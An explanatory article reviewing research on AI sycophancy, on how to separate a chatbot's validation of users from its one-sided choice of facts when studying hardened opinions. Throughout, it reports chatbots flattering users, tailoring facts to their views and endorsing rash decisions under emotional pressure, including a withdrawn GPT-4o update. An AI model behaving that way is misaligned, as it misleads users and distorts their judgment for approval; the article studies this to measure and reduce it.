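# Validation or one-sided facts: finding out what makes an AI's answers change or harden opinions

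## What validation and one-sided facts are, and why they are hard to tell apart

In AI research, sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, approve of or flatter its user more than the facts or the situation warrant. Researchers paid more attention to it after April 2025, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI described the updated model as "noticeably more sycophantic" and said it tended to validate doubts and fuel anger.

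Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments in which people talk with an agreeable chatbot and then report their opinions. Some found that people ended up with more extreme opinions or felt surer of them. The cause is harder to establish because an agreeable answer usually combines approval of the user with facts that favour the user's side, and either could harden the opinion.

### One opinion, four replies

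Suppose a user writes that gun laws should be stricter. A chatbot could answer in any of these ways:

| Ingredients | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neither | "Proposals for stricter gun laws include background checks on private sales, waiting periods and limits on magazine size. Which would you like to talk about?" |
| Validation only | "That's a thoughtful position, and it's clear how much you care about people's safety. Which proposal would you like to talk about?" |
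| One-sided facts only | "The United States has more gun deaths per person than other rich countries. Australia tightened its gun laws in 1996, and its gun deaths fell over the following years." |
| Both | "That's a thoughtful position, and the record supports you. The United States has more gun deaths per person than other rich countries. Australia tightened its gun laws in 1996, and its gun deaths fell over the following years." |

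Validation is language that approves of the user or their view, or shows understanding of their feelings, without giving evidence about the issue. For example, the validation-only reply about guns contains no information about them.

One-sided presentation means giving mainly or only the facts that favour one position. Each fact may be true, as both are here, so a fact-checker going through the reply sentence by sentence would find no errors. But the reply omits that Australia's gun deaths were already falling before 1996, a trend that makes it harder to credit the new laws with the whole decline.

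Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, made much the same distinction when they coded transcripts of spoken conversations between people and GPT-4o. They counted a passage as validation if the model agreed in enthusiastic or superlative language that praised the user's insight, and as evidence if it introduced data, outside facts or examples that the user had not mentioned. They also recorded whether each passage strengthened or weakened the user's claim. Recording the direction matters because validation and supporting evidence can occur separately, as when a chatbot praises a person warmly while arguing against them.

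Sycophancy can contain validation, one-sided facts or both, and researchers have not settled on one way to measure it. Frantzi and colleagues found that earlier work treated it variously as departing from the correct answer, mirroring the user's politics, or affirming the user too much in personal matters. The three papers that Iyer (2025) reviewed in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* differ in the same way. One tested whether models gave up a true answer to agree with the user, another counted how often models endorsed users' actions, and the third instructed a chatbot to validate political beliefs. Findings about "sycophancy" from one of these papers do not necessarily apply to what the others studied.

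The words "beyond what the facts warrant" are an important part of the definition. SycEval, the test of mathematical and medical answers in Iyer's review, classed 58.19% of interactions as sycophantic, but it covered cases in which a user pushed a model towards the right answer as well as cases in which the user pushed it towards a wrong one. Most people would call a change towards the right answer learning. Similarly, the evidence on some questions favours one side, and a reply that reflects this does the user no disservice.

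One check for sycophancy is to ask what the same system would tell someone with the opposite opinion. If a supporter of looser gun laws gets facts against regulation and an opponent gets facts in favour of it, the model is selecting facts to suit the user, which is sycophancy. If both get the same one-sided list, the model has a lean of its own. Some models do have such a lean. When Frantzi and colleagues gave GPT-4o no position to defend in conversations about feminism, people's opinions still shifted in a pro-feminist direction. So a user who already holds the view a model favours may get one-sided facts without any sycophancy.

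### Why ordinary answers mix them

A chatbot that tells someone they are right about gun laws will normally go on to explain why, using facts that support that person's side. Praise alone would seem odd in reply to a political opinion, and a list of favourable facts with no word of agreement would seem a little cold.

Validation and one-sided facts can also have some of each other's effects. A user who gets only supporting facts may well conclude that the chatbot agrees with them, and feel approved of. A user who thinks the chatbot knows a great deal about gun policy could reasonably take "you're right" as evidence and become more confident, even though the chatbot has cited nothing.

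Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one reveals little about what changes people's opinions. In an invented example, two groups start with an average of 70 on a 0-to-100 scale of support for stricter gun laws. One group talks with an agreeable chatbot and ends at 76, while the other talks with a neutral chatbot and ends at 71. The agreeable chatbot raised support by five points more than the neutral one. Praise might account for all five points, the facts might, or each might account for part. Or neither might have any effect alone, because people only take in the facts once praise has put them at ease. The averages fit all of these explanations, and a larger sample would only measure the five-point difference more precisely.

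A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from hardening opinions needs to know whether praise or the choice of facts is responsible, because each calls for a different repair. If praise is responsible, it would be enough to instruct or train the model to drop the compliments, without changing its facts. If the choice of facts is responsible, that repair would make the chatbot drier, but it would harden opinions just as much. The developer would then have the much harder job of making the model raise evidence that the user did not ask for and may not enjoy reading, and someone would have to decide what a fair selection looks like. In the 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Steve Rathje and colleagues traced the hardening of political opinions to one-sided facts and people's enjoyment to validation. If this finding holds up, removing the praise would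 make the chatbot less enjoyable and do little to stop it from hardening opinions.

### What it means for an opinion to harden

Attitude extremity is how far an opinion lies from the midpoint of the scale, whichever side it is on. On a scale from 0 to 100 the midpoint is 50, so

extremity = |opinion − 50|.

A person at 70 and a person at 30 both have an extremity of 20. If the first moves to 75 and the second to 25, both now have an extremity of 25, but their average opinion is still 50. A sycophantic chatbot pushes people on opposite sides in opposite directions like this, so a researcher who looked only at the average could miss its effect.

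Attitude certainty is how sure a person says they are of their opinion. It needs a separate question because an extremity score doesn't measure it. For example, someone's rating on gun laws can stay at 70 while their certainty rises from 55 to 80.

Psychologists treat extremity as one aspect of an attitude's strength, along with others such as its importance to the person. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, cite older studies in which people with extreme attitudes behaved more consistently with them and resisted persuasion more than moderates did. They also tended to think that a larger share of others agreed with them.

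Reinforcement strengthens the view a person already holds, and conversion moves them towards another. A supporter of stricter laws who goes from 70 to 80 shows reinforcement. If they go from 70 to 55 instead, they have moved towards the other side without crossing over. An extremity score, which measures distance from the midpoint of 50, can't distinguish reinforcement from conversion without the direction of change, because someone who goes from 60 to 20 has changed sides and yet their extremity has risen from 10 to 30.

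Validation and one-sided facts may not work equally well for changing opinions and for hardening them. A convinced supporter of gun control has probably met the standard arguments for it, so a chatbot on the same side may have little new to offer. Opposing facts are more likely to be new to them. When the chatbot agrees with the user, praise and facts both support the user's existing view. When it disagrees, praise might make the user more willing to consider the facts, or it might reassure them that they don't need to change their mind. An experiment on changing opinions can therefore provide only suggestive evidence about how opinions harden.

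A person who starts at 95 on a scale that ends at 100 can become only five points more extreme, so a study with many committed partisans may understate how much reinforcement occurred.

### The same question before chatbots

Social psychologists debated a similar problem seventy years ago. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) criticized researchers for lumping together every effect that a group has on a person, and proposed two kinds of influence. Informational influence leads someone to accept information from another person as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads someone to conform to another's positive expectations, because meeting them feels good and failing to meet them does not. They wrote that the two commonly occur together, but that a person can also fit in by voicing a view they don't believe,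 or accept an opponent's evidence without wanting to agree.

In their experiment, 101 students did a very easy task, matching the length of a line to one of three others. Before answering, each student learned the answers of three other participants. In 12 of the 18 trials in each series, those answers were unanimous and plainly wrong. Some students sat face to face with the other participants, who were accomplices of the experimenters. Some sat behind partitions, answered by pressing a button and saw the others' supposed choices as lights on a panel. The experimenters told another set of students, also behind partitions, that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets.

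Over two series, students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the majority when face to face and 5.92 when behind partitions. With the group prize they made 12.47, about twice the partition figure. The majority gave the same wrong answers in every condition, so the increase is hard to attribute to information. Although the prize was for accuracy, students who felt they owed something to their group followed it into more mistakes. The samples were small, with 13 to 15 students per condition, and the 5.92 errors behind partitions are not a clean measure of informational influence, since many students had not grasped that their answers were anonymous.

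Part of the experiment comes closer to a chatbot that takes its user's side. Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned the others', signed the sheet and knew that they would hand it in. When they answered face to face, their errors fell to 2.52. Deutsch and Gerard saw this as normative influence to stick to one's own judgment, and they predicted that it would be stronger when another person's expectations supported one's own. Validation seems to be such a case. Their evidence for the prediction was mixed. Writing on an erasable pad that nobody else would see helped students less than signing a sheet did, but writing on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away helped about as much as signing one.

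Validation corresponds only roughly to normative influence, and one-sided facts only roughly to informational influence. The accomplices gave answers without reasons, but Deutsch and Gerard still thought that a unanimous verdict from three apparently honest observers was strong information. By the same logic, a user can take a chatbot's "you're right" as evidence that they are right, as well as enjoy hearing it.

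Researchers disagreed more sharply about group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean the same way to become more extreme after they discuss an issue together. In one early study, French students who liked de Gaulle liked him more after discussion. Brauer and colleagues set out the two main explanations. According to persuasive-arguments theory, each member starts with a few of the available arguments, mostly for the side the group favours, and by sharing them members give each other new reasons for the view they already held. According to social comparison theory, members discover that others share their opinion more than they had thought, and become more extreme because they want to be further than average in the direction the group favours. Researchers had evidence for both. Opinions became more extreme when people were shown new arguments without learning anyone's position,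 and also when they learned others' positions without any discussion.

In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur maintained that arguments were enough to cause polarisation, and that social comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient. They were answering Sanders and Baron, who thought that comparison gave people the motive to shift their opinions and that arguments only made the shift easier.

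The social comparison and shared arguments theories both predict that a like-minded group will polarise, so studying such a group can't distinguish between them. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes a test that uses groups made up of two opposed camps of similar size. Social comparison implies that the camps will move apart, while shared arguments should bring them together. In two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the camps moved much closer together, although some ordinary polarisation also appeared. They converged less on popular topics, perhaps because people had already heard most of the arguments.

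This result supported the argument theory but did not rule out social comparison. In 1986 Daniel Isenberg published a meta-analysis of the existing experiments and concluded that both processes contribute and that each can operate without the other, though arguments tended to have larger effects. This literature alone gives modest support to the view that a chatbot's one-sided facts affect opinions more than its validation does. The support is only modest because social comparison concerns a person's standing among their peers, and it is far from clear that people compare themselves with a chatbot in that way.

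People in a discussion state their own opinions as well as hear others', and repeatedly stating an opinion might harden it without any influence from others. This possibility, which Brauer and colleagues tested, also applies fairly well to chatbots. They had 140 students in 35 groups of four exchange views in one-minute pairings. A fixed schedule varied how often each student spoke about an issue separately from how often they heard about it. Repeated expression alone made attitudes reliably more extreme, and the effect was larger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments.

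A chatbot user does much the same thing. They state their opinion, the chatbot rephrases it in better prose, and they state it again. Their view could harden even if the chatbot offers no compliments or new facts. Frantzi and colleagues asked their control group to record their views on feminism aloud with no AI present, to separate the effect of voicing an opinion from the effect of the chatbot.

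## How an experiment separates the two

To separate validation from one-sided facts, researchers need conversations that contain one without the other, and they need to assign people to those conversations at random. If people chose their own chatbot, those who picked a flattering one might already have been growing surer of their opinions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversations, so any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from what the researchers varied.

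### Crossing the ingredients

In a two-by-two factorial design, researchers assign the two ingredients independently. Each person talks with one of four chatbots, which match the four replies about gun laws: neither ingredient, validation only, one-sided facts only, or both.

In an invented example, 1,200 people rate their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and 300 of them talk with each chatbot. The table gives the mean change in extremity, in points.

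| | No one-sided facts | One-sided facts |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | 0 | 2.0 |
| Validation | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Let N, V, F and B stand for the mean change with neither ingredient, validation only, facts only and both. An ingredient's main effect is the average difference it makes, taken over the conversations with and without the other ingredient:

main effect of facts = ½[(F − N) + (B − V)] = ½[2.0 + 3.0] = 2.5

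main effect of validation = ½[(V − N) + (B − F)] = ½[0.5 + 1.5] = 1.0

The interaction is the amount by which one ingredient's effect changes when the other is present:

interaction = (B − F) − (V − N) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0

Here validation adds 0.5 points without facts and 1.5 points with them, so the interaction is 1.0 point. Comparing the effects of facts gives the same result, since they add 2.0 points without validation and 3.0 with it. A positive interaction would fit the idea that people take in facts more readily once praise has put them at ease, though it would also fit other explanations.

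The coefficient for validation in a published regression table can differ from its main effect. If the analyst codes each ingredient as 0 or 1 and includes the interaction, the coefficient is V − N, or 0.5. This is validation's effect in conversations without facts, and it is half the main effect.

A main effect can be a poor summary when the interaction is large. In a two-by-two experiment, Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with chatbots built on GPT-4o. Two of the chatbots began with both sides and then argued only for the participant's side, while the other two gave pros and cons throughout. One chatbot of each type complimented participants and the other had a neutral manner. Among participants who got no compliments, the one-sided chatbot seemed more authentic than the balanced one (4.09 versus 3.71 on a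 seven-point scale). Among those who got compliments, it seemed less authentic (3.55 versus 4.03). The main effect of one-sidedness is the average of that 0.38 rise and 0.48 fall, or −0.05, which on its own would suggest that one-sidedness made no difference to how authentic a chatbot seemed.

### What a non-significant result means

People's opinions shift for all sorts of reasons, so each mean in the invented example comes with some error. Suppose the standard deviation of the changes, σ, is 10 points, and n is the 300 people in each cell. Then

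standard error of a main effect = σ/√n = 10/√300 = 0.58

standard error of the interaction = 2σ/√n = 1.15

Both calculations use all four means, but the interaction's standard error is twice as large as a main effect's because a main effect is the average of two differences, while the interaction is one difference minus the other.

By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The facts effect, at 4.3 standard errors, is significant, and the validation effect, at 1.7, is not. The 95% confidence interval for validation runs from about −0.1 to 2.1 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with one nearly as large as the 2.5 points estimated for facts. Reporting that "validation had no effect" would therefore be a mistake. If validation truly added 1.0 point, an experiment of this size would give a non-significant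 result about six times in ten.

To show that validation does little, a researcher has to decide beforehand what size of effect would matter, and then show that the confidence interval excludes it. If that size is 1.5 points, the estimate of 1.0 doesn't support the claim, because its interval runs from −0.1 to 2.1. An estimate of 0 with the same standard error would support it, because the interval would run from −1.1 to 1.1.

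It is also a mistake to conclude that facts have the larger effect just because their effect is far beyond the significance threshold and the validation effect falls short of it. The researcher has to test the difference between the two effects, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.82 and an interval from about −0.1 to 3.1. Facts probably have the larger effect, but the experiment hasn't quite established this because the interval includes zero.

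Interactions need far larger samples. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that really exists, and for 80% power the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. For an interaction of 1.0 point,

n = (2.8 × 2σ / 1.0)² = 56² ≈ 3,100 people per cell,

or more than 12,000 in all. A main effect of the same size needs about 780 per cell. Few experiments with live chatbots come near 12,000 participants, so most reports of "no significant interaction" carry little information about whether praise and facts strengthen each other.

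Sun and Wang planned for a medium-sized interaction, which they calculated would take at least 128 people. The interaction they found for authenticity was much smaller, and reliably detecting one of that size would take nearer 380. They also looked at whether opinions about self-driving cars held or hardened, and here the numbers are weaker still. The share of people whose opinion stayed put or moved further in its original direction was as follows:

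| | Balanced content | One-sided content |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral manner | 57.1% | 72.9% |
| Compliments | 60.4% | 67.9% |

By the formulas above, one-sided content raised the share by 11.7 percentage points and compliments lowered it by 0.9. With about 56 people per chatbot, each main effect has a standard error of at least 6 points, so even the 11.7-point increase is a little short of significance and isn't strong support for facts over validation. The interaction is −8.3 points, with a standard error of about 13. The measure also counts people who didn't move at all, and the average change that Sun and Wang list beside these shares was slightly larger with the balanced chatbots. They found no significant change in attitudes overall and advise caution about the pattern.

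### Removing, comparing and coding

A factorial experiment requires four working chatbots, some of which sound unnatural. In a removal design, researchers start with a conversation that includes both validation and one-sided facts, take out one of them and measure how much of the effect disappears. This design needs fewer versions, and its starting point is close to what people encounter in ordinary use.

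The percentages from such a design are easy to misread. In the invented example, the full conversation raises extremity by 3.5 points. Removing validation cuts the rise to 2.0, a loss of 43%, and removing facts cuts it to 0.5, a loss of 86%. The losses add up to 129% because one point of the rise requires both ingredients and is therefore counted in both losses. So if removing the facts wipes out 86% of an effect, validation does not necessarily account for the other 14%. Adding up the effects of each ingredient alone has the opposite problem, since 0.5 for validation and 2.0 for facts total only 2.5, one point short of the full rise.

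Removing one element from a chatbot's answers usually changes other parts of them too. A chatbot told not to cite facts may fill the gap with anecdotes or extra warmth, and the researchers then measure the effect of swapping facts for whatever replaced them.

Another approach is to write many prompts, some that ask the chatbot for evidence and others that ask for stories, moral appeals or rapport. Researchers randomly assign people to the prompts and test whether those that produce more fact-checkable claims per conversation also change opinions more. This approach can cover far more ways of talking than a four-cell design, but a prompt that increases the number of claims may also change how long and confident the chatbot's answers are. To test the effect of validation, researchers would also have to score how much the chatbot expresses approval in the same conversations.

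Researchers can also leave the chatbot unmodified and code its replies afterwards for both ingredients. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured how far an AI's advice favoured the considerations on the user's side and how agreeable and flattering its language was. This kind of coding shows how much of each ingredient people get in practice, which an experiment with exaggerated chatbots can't. But users influence the replies they receive. Someone who is already convinced may write in a way that draws more agreement from the model, and then end up with a firm opinion for reasons unrelated to the reply.

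### Choosing the comparison

The measured effect of an agreeable chatbot depends on what the comparison group does. If that group chats about something unrelated, such as pets, the difference between the groups includes the effect of thinking and talking about the issue. That effect could be large, since Brauer and colleagues found that people's attitudes became more extreme when they merely stated them repeatedly. Having the comparison group discuss the same issue with a neutral AI removes most of it. If the group talks to a challenging AI instead, people's opinions may soften, which would make an agreeable chatbot appear to harden opinions even if it had no effect.

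Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week experiment on personal advice for *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. People who talked with a sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people who talked with a challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who talked with a neutral one. Without the neutral AI for comparison, the researchers could have concluded that sycophancy raised certainty, when the challenging AI may have lowered it.

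Language models tend to agree with users even when not instructed to. To build a neutral AI, Ibrahim and colleagues therefore had the model write a reply without telling it which side to take, then used a second call to the model to delete any remaining validating language. They gave the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions the same instructions on tone, formatting and style. This comparison works well for their question about active affirmation, but it doesn't separate validation from one-sided facts. Besides leaving out validation, the neutral AI offered several perspectives, while the sycophantic one supported the user's.

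To test the effect of one-sided facts, researchers must also decide what the other chatbots will give instead. If those chatbots give no facts, the comparison measures the effect of receiving facts combined with the effect of the facts being one-sided. If they give balanced facts, as two of Sun and Wang's did, it measures only the effect of one-sidedness, which is closer to the everyday worry about agreeable chatbots.

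*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a preregistered two-by-two experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters rank candidates in order of preference. Participants got search results biased for or against the system, in a neutral or highly sycophantic tone. The bias had a strong effect on their attitudes, and the tone had a smaller but significant effect. That ordering agrees with the group-discussion research on arguments and social comparison. But some of the difference in strength may arise because the experiment compared two opposite slants, which are roughly twice as far apart as either is from balanced information, while it compared the sycophantic tone only with a neutral one. The researchers also didn't match the bias to each person's existing view, so their result bears more on persuasion than on hardening.

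Without the right comparison, an experiment can attribute an effect to the wrong ingredient. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had earlier argued that training models to be warmer made them less reliable. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations rewritten in a warm tone and, as a control, on the original conversations. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.74 on a test of truthfulness before training and 0.65 after training on either version, so warmth can't explain the drop. The experiment tested models' accuracy rather than people's opinions, but an experiment on people could also identify the wrong cause if it lacked an equivalent control.

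Researchers also need to control for length, because facts take up space and a longer reply may make the AI look more knowledgeable whatever it contains. They can set a word limit or add neutral material to the other versions, such as an account of how a gun bill passes through Congress. Sun and Wang didn't standardise the length of their conversations. They also told the neutral chatbots to be concise and professional and the complimentary ones to be conversational, so the apparent effect of compliments could partly come from informality or length. They acknowledge that their neutral style was also formal.

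If a chatbot makes up some of its facts, false information may harden opinions, but the researcher meant to study the effect of selecting true information. Sun and Wang gave all four chatbots the same material on self-driving cars and told them to rely on nothing else, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A stricter experiment would check every claim. It could also assign true and false claims as a third factor, but that would require more cells and a larger sample.

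Finally, each outcome needs its own measure. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* compared chatbots with and without facts and found that extremity and enjoyment had different causes. A single score for "the effect of sycophancy" would have mixed the two together. Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. With five independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be significant even if there are no real effects, so it is better for researchers to name their main outcome in advance.

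### Leakage

A chatbot instructed to give supporting facts without praise may still open with "You raise an excellent point." This is called leakage, the unwanted presence of one ingredient in a condition meant to contain only the other, and it can bias the estimated effects. In another invented example, validation adds 2 points and facts add nothing, but the facts-only chatbot expresses half as much approval as the validating ones. The four means are then 0 for neither, 2 for validation only, 1 for facts only and 2 for both. The formulas give a facts effect of 0.5 instead of 0, a validation effect of 1.5 instead of 2, and an interaction of −1 instead of 0. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't correct them.

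Statisticians who study the effects of texts have met the same difficulty. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the necessary assumption separability, meaning that one can change the feature of interest without changing other features that also affect the reader. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) tries to do this by having a language model rewrite a text so that only one attribute changes, for instance by making it angrier, but notes that the rewrite may not isolate that attribute. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, found that estimates are significantly biased when they ignore the overlap between a text's features, and proposed a statistical correction.

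Sun and Wang's prompts show how easily leakage arises. They told the one-sided chatbots to acknowledge the points that participants raised, which is already a mild form of validation. They gave the complimentary chatbots the sample phrase "You're absolutely right!", which compliments participants but also takes their side on the issue. Participants hardly noticed a difference in manner. Their ratings of how complimentary, warm and friendly the chatbot seemed averaged 4.97 out of 7 with compliments and 4.81 without. Sun and Wang report this gap as significant (p = 0.012), but a gap of 0.16 between means with standard errors of 0.11 shouldn't produce a p value that small, so one of the figures may be wrong. If the ratings are right, the experiment was a weak test of compliments, and we can infer little about validation in general from the small effect of compliments on hardening.

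The simplest check is to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. The count should be about the same in conversations with facts only and those with both ingredients, and similarly low in conversations with validation only and those with neither. A balanced reply can contain as many claims as a one-sided one, so coders also have to record which side each claim favours, as Frantzi and colleagues did, and mark the approving passages separately. Coders shouldn't know which chatbot wrote the transcript, because expecting flattery will probably lead them to find it.

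Dropping the conversations in which coders find leakage can undo the random assignment. A chatbot may praise a user against its instructions because the user sought praise, so dropping those conversations would remove a particular kind of person from one group and leave similar people in the others. It is safer to find the problem in a pilot study and rewrite the prompts.

### Asking people what they noticed

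Supporting facts can feel like approval even when the transcript contains no praise for the user, and coders would miss this. A researcher therefore also needs participants' ratings, ideally using statements that measure different kinds of agreeableness separately.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a short questionnaire that the experiment could use. The researchers drew on earlier research and dictionary definitions to list nine possible facets of sycophancy, including hedging, insincerity and deference to authority, and wrote 30 statements to cover them. Across three studies, 877 people each read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together, and cut the list to eight statements in three groups.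 The table gives the average ratings in their second study for a chatbot instructed to flatter and agree and for one instructed to challenge the user.

| Factor | Statements about the chatbot | Flattering chatbot | Challenging chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint; disagreed with the user's points (reversed); questioned the user's assumptions (reversed) | 4.46 | 2.70 |
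| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery; seemed eager to please; put getting into the user's good graces first | 3.82 | 2.17 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; seemed excited to engage | 3.93 | 3.51 |

In the third study, the three-factor model fit new ratings acceptably on most measures, and much better than a single-factor model did. People who saw more obsequiousness in the chatbot trusted it less, while those who saw more excitement trusted it more.

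A chatbot that lists evidence for the user's view without praising the user would still score high on Uncritical Agreement, because it supports the view and questions nothing. A high total score in the facts-only condition would therefore not prove that the chatbot had also praised the user. Obsequiousness is the more useful factor for detecting praise, and it should be about as low with facts only as with neither ingredient. None of the eight statements covers whether the chatbot left out facts on the other side, so researchers would have to add a question of their own, such as whether the chatbot presented both sides fairly.

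The raters in these studies were onlookers, and Rehani and colleagues point out that the person being flattered may not recognize it as flattery. Participants who rate their own chatbot could miss leakage that a stranger would spot, so their ratings should supplement rather than replace blind coding.

Rehani and colleagues also had three AI models apply the scale to 838 conversations. All three easily distinguished the flattering chatbot from the challenging one, but they separated the factors less convincingly. Human raters' excitement scores for the two chatbots differed by only about 0.4 points, while the AI raters' scores differed by around 2 points, nearly as much as on the other factors. The AI raters may have formed one general impression of each chatbot and scored every statement to match. This poor separation is a serious fault in a leakage check, which depends on telling one ingredient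 from another.

### Fixed facts with added emotion

A study of validation could copy the way Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) constructed their conversations in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*. They studied whether AI models encourage rash decisions more when the user is upset. People tend to express their feelings over several messages, so comparing emotional with unemotional chats would normally confuse the effect of emotion with the effect of length.

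The experiment used scripts for three imaginary users, each about to quit a job on thin evidence. One was a 29-year-old office worker who wanted to write full time and had about 500 followers, US$75 a month from writing and six months of savings. The "cold" version gave all the facts in one message. The "neutral" version spread the same facts over several messages, and the "distress" version did the same but added burnout and desperation. In every version, the user then said they were sure and asked whether it was a good choice. After the model replied, the user told it to just say it would be fine.

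The researchers ran 324 of these conversations across six commercial models. They checked that the facts matched across versions and that emotion appeared only where it should. One of the six models scored the replies for encouragement from 0 to 100, without being told which version each came from. Because this scorer was itself being tested, the researchers had a model from a different company score everything again, and the two rankings agreed closely. They also found that some replies in the first round of data had been cut off, which had made two of the most advanced models look unaffected by emotion. When they collected those replies again, both models turned out to be susceptible.

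Encouragement averaged 12.2 in the cold version, 18.6 in the neutral version and 31.5 in the distress version. The 12.9-point difference between neutral and distress is good evidence that emotion matters, because both versions had the same facts and number of turns. The distress version probably had more words, though, since the distressed user had more to say.

Shin and colleagues go further and conclude that emotion was responsible "rather than" conversation length, because the 6.4-point difference between cold and neutral was not significant (p = 0.083). This is a mistake, because one difference can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. Here the two differences are 6.5 points apart, and a rough calculation from the published figures puts the standard error of that gap at 4 to 6 points. Emotion may well matter more than length, but the data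 are not enough to establish that. Shin and colleagues do acknowledge in their discussion that length may contribute something.

The users were scripts, so the experiment shows that emotion changes what a model writes but not how that writing affects people's decisions. To adapt it, a researcher would keep the facts in the chatbot's replies the same, add praise to some of the replies and show them to real participants.

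That researcher would also need a different score. Four of Shin and colleagues' eight items measure encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone, and the other four measure warnings and calls for caution, which lower the total. If a model became one point warmer on each of the first four items and kept every warning, its score would rise by 12.5, almost exactly the effect of emotion that they found. The score could rise just as much if the model became no warmer but dropped some of its warnings, though that would be a very different reply for someone about to quit their job.

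## Political chats with agreeable chatbots, with and without facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint that Rathje and colleagues posted in September 2025, comes closest to directly testing whether validation or one-sided facts harden opinions. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. The first two tested whether an agreeable chatbot hardens political opinions, and the third removed the facts from some of the conversations. In a January article for the psychology news site PsyPost, Hedrih (2026) noted that the work had not been peer reviewed. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) still cites the preprint's first version.

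### Gun control and three other topics

In the first experiment, 1,083 people in the United States had a short discussion with GPT-4o. The researchers assigned each of them at random to one of four versions:

- The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate and affirm the participant's view of gun control.
- The disagreeable chatbot had instructions to question that view and open the participant up to other perspectives.
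- The unprompted chatbot discussed gun control without any instructions from the researchers.
- The control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats.

Participants rated their support for gun control, and their certainty about it, before and after the conversation. According to Iyer, the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. On a scale from 0 to 100, a change of 2.68 would move someone from 70 to just under 73. The shift is small, but it followed a single short chat, and a few people may have moved much further than the average.

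Accounts of the study differ on how large an effect the disagreeable chatbot had. In the gun-control experiment, it lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. Rathje and colleagues write in their abstract that disagreeable chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty, but this summarises all three experiments and doesn't mean that each one found a decrease compared with its control group.

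Because the control group chatted about pets, some of the 2.68-point increase could come from discussing gun control with any partner. The unprompted chatbot is a partial check because its users also discussed gun control. The researchers had predicted that it would raise extremity, but it did not do so significantly. Discussion alone therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though it could explain some of it. With about 270 people per group and the standard deviation of 10 points from the last section's invented example, the experiment would detect a true one-point increase only about one time in five.

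The unprompted result is a little surprising, because chatbots tend to be agreeable without encouragement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a user who is likely to get an affirming reply whether they ask if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. GPT-4o may have been more even-handed about gun control. If so, the experiment shows how a chatbot made deliberately agreeable can affect political opinions, but it is much weaker evidence of how the ordinary product was affecting them.

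The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly similar in each experiment, which was sensible because some models lean towards one side whoever they are talking to. A chatbot that leaned towards regulation would harden the opinions of people who favour gun control and soften those of people who oppose it. In a balanced sample, the two effects on average extremity would largely cancel out, so a general lean is a poor explanation for the increase.

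In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with one of the same four types of chatbot, this time built on GPT-5. The researchers also added a measure of participants' engagement with the AI. The broader range of topics makes it less likely that the effect is specific to gun control. But if the researchers divided people evenly, each combination of topic and chatbot had only about 85 participants, too few to tell whether opinions on abortion, for example, harden more easily than opinions on healthcare.

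### Taking the facts out

The third experiment followed the procedure of the first, with 1,183 participants and three models: GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers dropped the unprompted chatbot and made two versions each of the sycophantic and disagreeable ones. One version provided facts about the topic, and the other only validated or only disagreed. Including the control, there were five conditions.

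| Chatbot | Attitude to the user's view | Facts about the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic, with facts | Approves | Supporting the user |
| Sycophantic, without facts | Approves | None |
| Disagreeable, with facts | Challenges | Opposing the user |
| Disagreeable, without facts | Challenges | None |
| Control | Does not discuss it | None |

Iyer reports that people who talked with the sycophantic chatbot that gave facts ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked with the disagreeable chatbot that gave facts. When neither chatbot gave facts, the researchers found no difference. They concluded that one-sided facts caused the effects on extremity and certainty, and that validation caused people's enjoyment.

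Letting both sides have facts was a good decision, because it makes the direction of the facts a much better explanation for the gap than their presence or the length of the replies. But none of the five chatbots gave balanced facts, so the experiment can't show how much more a one-sided selection hardens opinions than a balanced one does.

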